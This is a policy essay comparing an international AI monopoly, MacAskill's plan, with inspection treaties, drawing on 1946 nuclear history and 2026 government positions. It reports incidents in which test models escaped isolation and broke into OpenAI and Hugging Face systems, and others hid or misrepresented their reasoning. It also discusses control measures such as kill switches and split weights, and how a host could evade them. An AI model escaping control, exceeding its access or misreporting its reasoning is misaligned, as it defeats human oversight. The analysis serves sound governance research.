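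MacAskill's plan for an international AI project, published by Forethought, would put half of the computing in the United States. He argues that this would make the project more attractive to the Americans, who also generally have cheaper electricity and could expand the supply more easily. The other eight founders would average about 6 per cent each, but his draft treaty would allow a single founder to have all of the other half.

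Suppose the project owned the equivalent of a million H100 chips, half of them in the United States. On the earlier assumptions about speed and utilisation, the American half could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the project's threshold, in about 58 days. If the eight smaller founders split the other half equally, each would have 62,500 chips and need about 15 months. They could match the American pace only by combining sites on several continents, and slow connections between those sites would waste some of their computing power.

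This is not a balance by the standard of 1946, because it resembles the five-plant example with one plant eight times as large as any other. The plan therefore depends on MacAskill's two technical safeguards against an American takeover, the kill switches and the divided model weights, but his draft treaty mentions neither.

### Kill switches for nine governments

The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Forethought does not explain how these would work, but engineers could build them in two main ways. The simpler kind sends a command to stop, which a host could block by cutting the cable or removing the receiver before seizing the site. The other kind makes the chips stop unless they keep receiving fresh permission, signed with a secret digital key, so cutting the cable would shut them down.

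The second design is much stronger, but the host would still have the chips, and its engineers could try to extract the key or bypass the part of the chip that checks for permission. The secure processors proposed for inspection face the same problem. The United States, where Nvidia designs its chips, would be an especially difficult host to keep out. A model powerful enough to be worth seizing might also help the host find a flaw in the switch.

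Any of the nine switches could also stop the project needlessly. If each switch had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of being triggered by mistake or by a hacker, the project would have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown each year. The founders could reduce this risk by requiring several of them to act together, but then the United States could keep its machines running by persuading or delaying fewer governments.

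The switches would cover only the project's own data centres. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a government that was already breaking the treaty could order them to help. OpenAI's hardware alone could complete a training run at the project's threshold within weeks. To prevent this, the founders would need switches on every large cluster in the United States, including those that serve ordinary businesses.

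### Weights that no country can unlock alone

The second safeguard would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible".

The mathematics is well established. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret key into shares so that a chosen number of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is another point on the line. Anyone with two points can draw the line and read off the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. To require six shares, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

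Under such a rule, the United States would need five other founders to unlock the weights, but six of the eight smaller founders could unlock them without the United States if they had kept a copy of the encrypted file. They could then keep using the model after an American seizure, although with less computing power. This comes closer to the consultants' idea of a balance than dividing the data centres does.

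Dividing the key protects stored weights, but chips have to decrypt them to run the model. During training, the weights change constantly, and the latest version exists in full at the training site. A host that seized the site while the model was running might be able to copy the weights from the chips' memory. The sealed areas on Nvidia's chips are meant to prevent this, but a government might be able to break into them. The safeguard is therefore weakest when a new and powerful model has just started work, which is also when a government would have most reason to seize the site.

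Even if the kill switches and divided weights worked perfectly, the United States could train another model. The project would probably have hired an American company, whose engineers would remember the methods. The safeguards might give the other founders weeks or months, compared with the year or more that the consultants expected.

It is unclear what the other founders could do with that time. Forethought lists threats that might persuade the United States to join the project, and the same threats could discourage it from seizing the data centres. Other countries could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, but this would take effect slowly because the United States would keep the chips it already had. Cyberattacks or strikes on data centres would work faster, but they would mean attacking a nuclear power.

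### Attacks and takeovers in 2025 and 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in response to an American military operation, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attacks damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the data centre in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

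Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline without destroying the chips, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators. Owners can build underground, jam drones or install air defences, but these measures are expensive and may not stop a long campaign of cheap drone attacks. The same defences would also help a host defend a data centre it had seized.

This complicates the case for spreading an international project around the world. Using more host countries would reduce the lead that any one of them could gain, but would also expose more of the project to other countries' wars. The United States agreed in May 2025 to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so American companies already face part of this trade-off. H100 chips are also small enough to smuggle, although a few other designs are much harder to steal.

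A host government can also use its laws to take control without sending soldiers. It may be able to demand data from a company or make the company change how it operates, and even close allies have laws that do not always suit the United States. The host has further leverage because a large data centre is slow and expensive to move. Brookings treats this dependence on the host as a separate danger from physical attack, because a government can exploit it in an ordinary diplomatic dispute.

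In September 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself the right to block or reverse important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's operations in China, carmakers faced shortages, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. The retaliation worked within weeks because carmakers needed a steady flow of cheap parts. A host country that had seized hundreds of thousands of AI chips could keep using them for much longer before it needed replacements.

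## Would international ownership prevent misaligned AI, or only racing and misuse?

MacAskill included kill switches and divided weights in his plan to stop a government from taking over the project's AI. These measures would help against a misaligned model only if somebody recognised the problem before the model did serious harm or copied itself elsewhere. An international project could be safe from seizure, fairly governed and free of competitors, and still train a model with aims that nobody intended.

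### Uranium has no aims

Supporters of international ownership hope to reduce three dangers. Racing means developers cut corners on safety because they fear a competitor will finish first. Misuse means people use a working system to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or seizing power. Misalignment is a fault in the system itself that can cause damage even if the developers are careful and the users mean well.

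Barnard and colleagues designed their Authority to deal with racing and misuse. Uranium has no aims, so an Authority that controlled all of it would have had to guard only against people. The closest nuclear counterpart to misalignment is a reactor accident, which can happen no matter who owns the reactor. The comparison is loose, because a misaligned AI system, unlike a reactor, might behave differently when someone is testing it.

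A developer that is racing has less time to look for misalignment, so an arrangement that ended racing would help with alignment indirectly. International ownership could help directly only if the owner knew how to give a model the right aims.

### A mathematical model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, if a team does not mind who wins, to 1, if it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

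If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each settles on the same level of safety:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. If μ and e are both 1, four teams choose a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of a disaster is 75 per cent. The chance falls to 50 per cent with two teams, or with four teams and half the enmity. A single team has no rivals, so it takes full precautions and the risk disappears.

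International ownership could reduce the number of teams by merging them, and reduce enmity by giving every member a share in the result. It could reduce enmity among members even without a monopoly.

In the model, the risk rises from 75 to 80 per cent if the four teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, because teams that know they are weak, or only narrowly ahead, take fewer precautions. Inspectors who published each laboratory's progress might therefore make a race slightly more dangerous.

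These figures are illustrative and assume that full precautions always work. The model can show how competition makes developers careless, but it leaves out problems that even the most careful developer does not know how to solve.

How much a real monopoly would reduce racing depends on who stays outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A project that China refused to join would therefore have only about six months, plus any lead it gained from its extra computing power.

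Merging only the western developers might intensify the race with China, according to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). China might merge its own developers in response and try harder to steal the western model. A government that had set up the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead. Forethought thinks regulation could restrain much of the racing between western companies without merging them.

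### Theft, customers and secret loyalties

A monopoly has some advantages in preventing misuse by outsiders. When several developers have frontier models, a thief who wants any one of them needs to break into only the least secure developer. A single project would leave fewer places to attack and would probably get more help from government security agencies. But Forethought points out that a more valuable target attracts more determined attackers, and that a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. Forethought's researchers could not tell whether theft would become less likely overall.

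The project could also refuse dangerous customers without losing them to a competitor. The draft treaty that Forethought published requires that models be unable to help anyone carry out catastrophic plans, such as making a new biological weapon.

Misuse by the owner would be harder to detect, because there would be fewer independent experts to expose it. Someone inside the project could give the model a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person or faction while it appeared to serve everyone. MacAskill's draft would forbid the project from making its AI loyal to any single country or person, but the other members would have no reliable way to check that it had complied.

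### Four developers or one

Having fewer developers also means fewer chances of a fatal mistake. As an example with invented figures, suppose four developers each build a powerful AI system, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all four avoid one is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 19 per cent. With only one developer, it is 5 per cent.

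Now suppose all four use the same training method, which has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. The flaw would ruin every system built this way, so the risk is 5 per cent whether there are four developers or one.

Both kinds of mistake can occur together. If q is the chance of a shared flaw, p is each developer's chance of making a fatal mistake of its own, and n is the number of developers, then:

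chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of a shared flaw | Each developer's own risk | Disaster with four developers | Disaster with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | None | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 59% | 53% |
| 99% | 5% | 99% | 99% |

A monopoly removes nearly three-quarters of the risk if developers' mistakes are independent, but makes almost no difference if a shared flaw is nearly certain. Real developers probably fall between these two cases. A badly designed test or a weak password is one company's own mistake, but the leading laboratories all pretrain their models and then use reinforcement learning, so a deep problem with those methods would affect them all.

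In the example, the total risk depends on the number of developers, but each new system brings its own risk. A monopoly that built four powerful systems in succession, each with an independent 5 per cent risk, would also face a total risk of 19 per cent. It would reduce the danger only if it built fewer such systems than the competing companies would have, or built them more carefully.

A sole developer might also be less careful. If developers' mistakes are independent, its risk could rise from 5 to almost 19 per cent before the merger did more harm than good. But if the whole risk comes from a shared flaw, any extra carelessness makes the world less safe.

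Several developers also have more chances to succeed than one. If each of four developers had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to align powerful AI, the chance that at least one would find it would be 59 per cent. This would prevent a disaster only if the others adopted the method in time. Forethought's study of a single western project suggests that competition might help, because companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

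A monopoly could keep some of this variety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a separate team for each line of alignment research, since nobody knows which will work. The recommendation is for a US government project, but it would suit an international one equally well.

### Using the extra time

The main indirect benefit of a monopoly is time. Forethought argues that even short pauses could be hugely valuable once AI does much of the work of improving AI and its abilities rise very quickly. Researchers could test one model thoroughly before using it to build the next, and the project could develop helpful abilities before dangerous ones.

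A monopoly would also pool safety research, though governments could do this without one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together, as CERN does for particle physics, and give them computing power and access to advanced models. The paper warns that companies might not grant enough access, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the models. A monopoly would avoid both problems because it would own the models and employ the researchers.

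However, MacAskill's project would begin by speeding up, with training runs perhaps three or ten times the usual size. If the compute needed for a given capability falls each year at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, a run three times the usual size would reach that capability about six months early, and a run ten times the usual size about a year early. The project would later have to slow down by at least that much to avoid reaching powerful AI sooner than companies would have.

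MacAskill accepts this trade because he would rather have more control over development than a later start. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the plan, gives as one reason that a month of delay will be worth more once AI systems can do research, because far more work will then go into safety. MacAskill thinks these AI researchers would not need to be perfectly aligned, because people could control or pay them if they were only about as capable as humans.

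According to the same footnotes, MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a relatively small effect, and more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either outcome would reduce the benefits of a monopoly.

The extra time helps only if the project is willing to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless central project could do more damage than the present arrangement, and proposes ways to make stopping easier. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse new training runs, and the team estimating the risks would be separate from the team managing them.

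MacAskill's draft is weaker here. If the United States used its majority to start a training run, the other founders could probably stop it only with the kill switches. A project designed to guard against misalignment would make it easy for a few members to stop a run and hard for one member to restart it.

### Alignment failures in 2026

Recent incidents suggest that careful ownership would not be enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes models that escaped the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests, so the incident is weak evidence of how its public products behave. But an international project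 would have to run similar tests, and could lose control of its models in the same way.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

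These sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their claims. If they are right, the two companies have the same problem despite having different owners and safety teams, as one would expect if the flaw lay in their shared methods. Their claims would also cast doubt on MacAskill's hope that people could control imperfectly aligned AI researchers, at least once those systems become much more capable than humans. Competition may still contribute to the problem. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety, and an international monopoly might relieve that pressure.

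A monopoly could withhold its strongest models from the public, but its own staff would still use them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot yet certify a model's aims, and an international owner would have no better way to do so. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

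According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, have begun assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. An international owner could give the same groups fuller access and let them publish more. They might find more faults, but they still could not prove that a model had none.

Companies have also shown they can slow down without a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes how new safeguards were guiding the pace of its work after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic told Mills it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. But each company decides for itself when to slow down and for how long, and a competitor may not follow. An international monopoly could make a pause apply to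 all its members, and so could an enforced cap on training.

### The case for letting nobody build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject both private and international development. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Engineers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its aims directly, so it may have quite different aims that emerge only in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system much smarter than people could then defeat humanity, and that nobody would get a second try.

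Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to international projects in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that alchemists who joined forces would have been no better at turning lead into gold, because none of them knew how. This corresponds to the row of the developer example in which a shared flaw is nearly certain. They agree with supporters of a monopoly that a joint project would need a ban on everyone else, but they want the ban without the project.

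Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the project's leaders would keep refusing dangerous proposals. The leaders might see approving research as part of their job, and researchers would promise cures for cancer and enormous wealth if the leaders approved their proposals. Yudkowsky and Soares see similar pressure behind two disasters in 1986. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a test after three earlier attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays, in each case partly because another postponement would have been embarrassing.

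Two famous disasters are too few to show how often officials give in, and If Anyone Builds It says it is less confident about institutions than about AI. But even a small error rate matters if officials keep making these decisions for decades. If an official reviewed 1,000 dangerous proposals and had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of approving each, the chance of approving at least one would be about 63 per cent. A ban on all such work would remove these decisions, though governments would still have to resist pressure to repeal it.

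Yudkowsky's earlier article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for a ban with "no exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". He wanted governments to be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre from the air, even at the risk of war. The institute's draft agreement is less stark, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a long halt. They want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

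Their draft leaves room for a joint project later. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. MacAskill would set up an international project first and use it to gain time for alignment research, whereas Scher and colleagues would want convincing results before the project went ahead.

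### Whether alignment needs more powerful models

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) replies that nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before one exists. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream instead of a direct desire to have children. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas developers can stop training, test the model and change their methods. They could also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer.

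Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these methods could fail as soon as a system became powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody could have safely tested them on such a system. Kraus sees no proof that the change would be so abrupt. Scher and colleagues also warn that AI systems safe enough to trust with alignment research may not be capable enough to solve alignment.

Events since then give both sides some support. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as soon as it finishes training. Its developers do hardly any safety testing, and hundreds of companies use it uncritically. Kraus thought this much carelessness implausible. In 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and by then both Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to make their strongest models safe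 enough to release. Unlike the developers in the story, real developers had not ignored the danger, but many of their own employees doubted that their companies could control it.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers can solve alignment using the models they already have. If they can, a ban would let them continue at little extra risk, while an international project would add risk by building more capable systems. If they need to study more powerful models, somebody eventually has to build one. A single monitored project that was free to stop would then be safer than four companies racing, provided its members agreed beforehand on what evidence would make them stop.

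## Which arrangement would governments accept?

Only governments could set up a single monitored AI project, and those with the most AI would have to give up the most. A government that joined an international monopoly would have to hand over an industry or force its companies to do so. Inspection would let it keep the industry, but it would have to admit outsiders, who might learn its secrets.

Either arrangement would mainly burden the United States and China, which have about 75 per cent and 15 per cent respectively of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most other governments could support an international monopoly without losing much, and might gain access to models they could not build. Inspection alone would reassure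 them but would not give them that access. Access matters to these governments. In consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

Zaidi and Dafoe identify two differences from the atomic case that make international ownership harder to accept now. First, governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI. Second, a country that can be sure of striking back after an attack gains little from extra nuclear weapons, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A government that gave up its AI programme might therefore lose an advantage that would have kept growing.

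### What Moscow refused and what it offered

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", as Wu recounts. He argued that an agency that owned and managed plants would interfere in countries' internal affairs and end up making arbitrary decisions on matters that belonged to their governments. He also rejected Baruch's inspectors, telling a committee of the UN commission in July 1946 that the proposed inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty and that the only real method of control was cooperation within the United Nations. Baruch replied that every treaty takes away some sovereignty, and that countries sign treaties freely because they benefit from them.

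The Soviet Union was willing to accept "periodic inspections" of declared plants, at fixed intervals. It would not let inspectors stay in a country permanently, and its proposals hardly dealt with hidden plants. American officials thought the scheme was "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports", and most members of the commission considered it an inadequate basis for a control system. The American plan would take effect in stages, and other countries could not tell when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to those it already had.

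American negotiators also disliked international ownership when it affected private property. Baruch told the groups led by Acheson and Lilienthal that his delegation would rather license private mines than have the Authority take them over, and he suggested the vaguer word "dominion" for the Authority's hold on raw materials. Wu concludes that American ideas about sovereignty and private ownership outweighed the technical case for international ownership of the mines. The delegation backed away from international ownership in the part of the atomic industry where private owners had the most to lose, and nearly the whole AI industry is privately owned.

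### Positions in 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and about 30 had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The signatories pointed to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems. They asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international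 institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models crossed agreed levels of ability.

The signatories cautiously supported inspection and standards but did not propose changing who owns the models. Their call is not binding, and testing before release would miss a model that a company used only internally.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies. In November, British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers shared testing practice and possible cooperation on computing but creates no legal obligations.

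President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, though he said American law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary (The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026)). His government accepts some testing by its own officials. Tanner and colleagues describe a June executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but which explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. A federal centre also has agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to evaluate their models.

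China prefers to work through the United Nations. Its ambassador there, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September that countries should give equal weight to development and security (Xinhua, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). In the same speech he spoke of exclusive "small circles" in technology (Sina News, *中方强调AI发展不应政治化*, 2026). In the summer he had listed open-source cooperation and shared benefits among China's principles for governing AI (China Daily, 2026). In a paper submitted to the UN in July, China called for equal sovereignty over AI (Tao and Sun, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, 2026).

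China is also building its own institution. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation, which involves neither ownership nor inspection. At home, the authorities published a new version of their AI safety framework on 14 September, with an updated classification of risks and recommended countermeasures (Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*).

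Both leading American developers want international cooperation. In May OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. At the Security Council in September, Altman asked for common ways to measure what models can do and for fast reporting of incidents. In November he and Brockman went further and proposed limits on what models can do, but they did not say who would check that developers kept to them.

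Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the same meeting that countries should start with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let governments assess frontier models for themselves (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Hallas notes that the September call echoes a global body that Anthropic had proposed (*Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). These proposals would let both companies keep their models and businesses, which makes the proposals easier for the companies to support.

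The table classifies each position by what it would involve internationally. "Standards" here means shared rules or measurements that give outsiders no right to check compliance.

| Government or company | What it supports | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories of the September call | Testing by independent evaluators, common standards, perhaps a body that enables verification | Inspection and standards |
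| United States | Voluntary testing by its own officials, no international control | None |
| China | Cooperation through the UN and its own new organisation | Standards |
| Britain | Shared testing practice and a global agreement, terms unspecified | Standards |
| OpenAI | American-led body that includes China, and agreed limits on ability | Standards |
| Anthropic | Narrow bans, with evaluation and verification | Inspection |

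### No government in the table backs a monopoly

Researchers have argued for an international monopoly, but none of these governments has proposed one, or even joint ownership without a ban on others training frontier models. The European Future AI Lab is the closest to joint ownership that governments have agreed on, and it leaves everyone else free to train such models.

Several governments have stated aims that a monopoly would frustrate. President Macron of France told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to join the race to build frontier AI. He also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use, which is a form of inspection. China supports open-source AI, which would conflict with a sole owner keeping its model weights secret, and it demands equal sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile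 with a ban on national projects. MacAskill's project would have the United States and eight of its partners as founders, so Beijing would probably regard it as one of the "small circles" Fu mentioned. Four of those partners (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) signed the September call, so they are at least interested in international control, but they asked for verification rather than a share in a joint project.

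Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals which would normally seem naive or extreme can become official policy when leaders believe a technology threatens humanity's existence. The United States adopted international control of atomic energy as its policy within a year of Hiroshima. But such support can be shallow and brief, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in the idea by mid-1946. Leaders in 1946 had also just seen the bomb destroy two cities. By contrast, the AI incidents of 2026 led about 30 governments to ask for testing but did not persuade Trump that the danger was real. A much worse accident might persuade him, though he could respond by taking over American laboratories instead of sharing them.

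### Inspection as a first step towards ownership

If governments will accept only inspection for now, they might still accept ownership later. An international owner would need a register of chips, an agreed training threshold and experienced staff, and an inspectorate could develop all three. Starting with inspection would also show whether it was enough before governments set up an international owner.

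The history of atomic energy gives little support to this hope. The IAEA has inspected national plants since the early 1960s, but no government has handed it an enrichment plant or a power reactor to run. Its fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds a small stock of uranium and does not include a plant. When Iraq's secret programme exposed the weaknesses of inspection, governments gave inspectors wider rights rather than reviving the 1946 plan. Governments did set up jointly owned plants such as Urenco's and Eurodif's, but mainly to secure their fuel supply and share costs.

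Limited inspection agreements have, however, led to stronger ones. Moscow's proposal in the 1940s for periodic visits to declared plants resembled the routine inspections in Iraq before 1991, and both were poorly suited to finding hidden sites. Most countries with safeguards agreements have since accepted the Additional Protocol, which goes much further. The Soviet Union, whose delegate had called Baruch's inspectors incompatible with sovereignty, later let American inspectors into its missile bases. An AI agreement could likewise begin with chip counts and later add traffic limits and repeated training runs, without ever leading to joint ownership.

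A plan in stages also has to convince the weaker side that the later stages will happen. In 1946 the United States asked other countries to open their territory to a search for uranium while it still had its bombs. Under a similar plan for AI, China would let inspectors count its chips in the first stage. American companies would keep their lead until a later ownership stage, which a future president might cancel. The United States, in turn, might worry that China would use the inspection stage to catch up.

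### Whether inspection rules out ownership

People who want an international monopoly might fear that an inspection treaty would make one impossible. A treaty that accepts national and private laboratories gives them legal standing, and each year the laboratories gain customers, investors and equipment that an international body would later have to buy or seize. Governments might also feel less urgency about creating a monopoly once inspectors were at work.

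In 2005, IAEA experts considered reserving uranium enrichment for multilateral plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which had helped make inspection acceptable to governments, was an obstacle to this form of international ownership.

The 1946 plan for international ownership had failed before governments set up international inspection. They suspended the UN talks in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and did not found the IAEA until 1957. The years without any agreement did more damage than inspection did, because countries used them to build national programmes. AI companies are adding chips much faster than governments built reactors in the 1950s, so waiting for an international monopoly could make one impossible to achieve. An inspection agreement would at least give governments a record of where the chips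 were.

Governments that hold out for ownership can also lose the chance of inspection. The UN majority refused the Soviet offer of inspection and got neither arrangement. The loss may have been small, since the offer barely covered hidden plants and the talks might have failed anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the episode is a single observation, so it cannot show how often a milder proposal would succeed.

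The wording of an inspection treaty may matter more than the choice to begin with inspection. Negotiators could avoid the difficulty that arose in 2005 by leaving out any permanent right to train frontier models. They could also make the terms expire after a few years, as Intelsat's first agreements did, so that governments would have to reconsider ownership. However, governments that admit inspectors usually want something in return, and in the nuclear treaty they obtained a guaranteed right to develop the technology. China's call for equal sovereignty suggests that it would ask for a similar guarantee for AI.
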